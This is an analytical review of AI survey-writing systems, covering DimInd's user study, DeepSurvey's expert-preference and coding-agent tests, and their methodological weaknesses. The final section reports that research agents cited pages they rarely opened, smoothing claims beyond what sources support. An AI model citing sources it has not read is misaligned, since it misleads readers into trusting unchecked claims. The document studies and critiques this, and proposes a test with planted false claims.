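Most survey-writing systems show the reader only the finished text. *Facets, Taxonomies, and Syntheses* (Fok, Siangliulue et al., 2025) describes DimInd, which also lets the reader explore the notes and categories.

The reader starts with a list of papers and adds a column for each question, such as what each study measured. A model fills every cell with one sentence. Clicking the sentence opens a longer summary, and another click opens the paper with a block of text highlighted. The system also sorts each column's entries into a *taxonomy*, a tree of categories and subcategories that the reader can rearrange. It then writes a synthesis, with citations, of the categories the reader selects.

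For the street-tree studies, a column showing what each study measured might separate asphalt from air temperatures. A reader could then see that the 12 °C and 1 °C figures are not comparable before any model used them in a sentence.

After the model writes a sentence in a cell, DimInd highlights the block of text in the paper that is most similar to it. That block may not support the claim, so the highlighting is less reliable than it looks, but it does take the reader to the paper's own wording.

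Fok and colleagues compared DimInd with a searchable list of papers used alongside ChatGPT. Each of 23 computer science researchers outlined part of a literature review in two 30-minute sessions, using a different system and a different set of 50 papers in each. They then rated both systems from 1 to 7.

| Median rating | List and ChatGPT | DimInd | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting information with little effort | 5 | 6 | Yes |
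| Sorting papers into categories | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| Finding connections they would have missed | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Verifying the model's information | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| Control over the process | 5 | 6 | No |
| Confidence in the outline | 4 | 5 | No |

The researchers who took part found checking easier with DimInd, and this finding is the most direct support here for the claim that traceable links help. But Fok and colleagues did not count errors, and they did not score the outlines because the outlines varied too much in form and content. The participants also knew which system was the new one, which may have influenced their ratings.

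However, click records show that only five of the twelve participants who generated a synthesis opened its citations. The others mostly treated it as text to copy into their outline. The links were one click away, but participants had only half an hour to organise 50 papers.

The participants valued the intermediate material more than the prose. To decide which papers to read, 19 of the 23 used the taxonomy and many used the table as an index. Several were reluctant to let a model write the final synthesis, partly because they wanted to keep their own voice. The evidence base would be useful to them even if no model wrote a review from it.

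### What experts preferred about DeepSurvey

For each of six topics, Yang and colleagues asked four annotators with research experience in the field to compare a DeepSurvey survey with a published one by human authors, without telling them which was which. The annotators preferred the DeepSurvey survey overall in 20 of the 24 comparisons (83.3%) and for depth in all 24. For writing quality, they preferred the DeepSurvey survey in 12 comparisons and the human one in 10, with two ties.

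These impressive results measure annotators' preferences, not whether sources support the claims. Annotators were asked to judge qualities such as organisation, clarity and insight, and were not asked to open any references, so a specific but false claim could have counted in a survey's favour.

The 24 judgements also cover only six pairs of surveys, all on AI or wireless communication. The human surveys appeared in 2025, so DeepSurvey may have had newer papers to draw on. The annotators could also check a random sample of claims from both surveys in each pair against their sources. They might still prefer DeepSurvey, but readers would then know how many errors came with the extra depth.

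Yang and colleagues do not encourage people to publish DeepSurvey's output or to share it without disclosing how it was made. They plan to release a tool that flags suspicious claims and citations, so readers would at least know which ones to check first.

### A survey as a coding agent's only source

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a survey helps an AI agent do research. They gave a coding agent eight hours to improve a basic *physics-informed neural network*, a program that learns an approximate solution to a physical equation. The agent received either one survey of the field or no survey, and had no internet access. The evaluation program then retrained the agent's method from scratch and measured its error on four problems.

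The table gives the relative error, which is the size of the difference from the correct solution divided by the size of that solution. Lower is better, and the overall figure is the average of the four.

| Survey supplied | Fluid flow | Heat, first problem | Heat, second problem | Wave | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0133 | 0.0178 | 0.0185 | 0.468 | 0.129 |
| Human-written | 0.0220 | 0.0259 | 0.0480 | 0.163 | 0.0648 |
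| SurveyForge | 0.0188 | 0.0260 | 0.0973 | 0.510 | 0.163 |
| DeepSurvey | 0.0136 | 0.0264 | 0.0118 | 0.0095 | 0.0153 |

The overall error with DeepSurvey's survey was less than a quarter of the error with the human survey and about an eighth of the error with no survey. It was also lower than the average of the best published results for the four problems (0.0381).

The wave problem accounts for nearly all of this advantage. Without that problem, the average error is 0.0173 with DeepSurvey and 0.0165 with no survey. The agent with no survey did slightly better than the one with DeepSurvey on the fluid problem and clearly better on the first heat problem. It also beat the agents with the other two surveys on every problem except the wave problem, where the human survey helped.

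For the wave problem, the agent searched DeepSurvey's text for "hyperbolic" and "wave equation", found only passing mentions, and then devised its own method. It built the network around d'Alembert's formula, which describes a wave as two waves travelling in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues argue that the survey had given the agent a deep enough understanding to do this. In its report, the agent credits the survey for other parts of the method, but the formula is well known, and the model could have reproduced it from its training data in any of the four conditions.

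There is also a serious possibility that the result is due to chance. The agent had three runs in each condition, and the table shows only the best. Yang and colleagues chose the best run because sessions sometimes failed for technical reasons, which would distort an average. But one lucky idea can decide the result, and a survey that makes the agent's results more variable tends to score higher even if they are no better on average. Reporting all the runs, and adding perhaps ten more per condition, would show whether DeepSurvey's survey regularly leads to a solution.

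The test has two strengths. A program measured the outcome, and the agent used a different model from the one that wrote the survey. But a survey can prompt a good idea even if many of its claims are unsupported, so a low error is weak evidence that the survey is accurate. The agent also received only the finished text, so the test doesn't show whether DeepSurvey's notes and comparison tables would have helped it more.

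### Would an agent follow the links?

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) reports that several research agents rarely opened the pages they cited in their own reports, even though agents can read much faster than people. Depending on the question set, OpenAI's Luna and Sol opened between 9% and 30% of cited links. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 opened less than 4%.

The agents cited mostly from search results, which can be enough to support a simple claim but may leave out conditions stated further down the page.

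An agent reading a linked survey might also accept its claims without opening the sources. If so, a system meant for agents should put the source passage beside the claim instead of relying on the agent to follow a link. Researchers could test this by planting false claims in a survey, giving one group of agents the links and another the source passages, and counting how many false claims each group used in its work.
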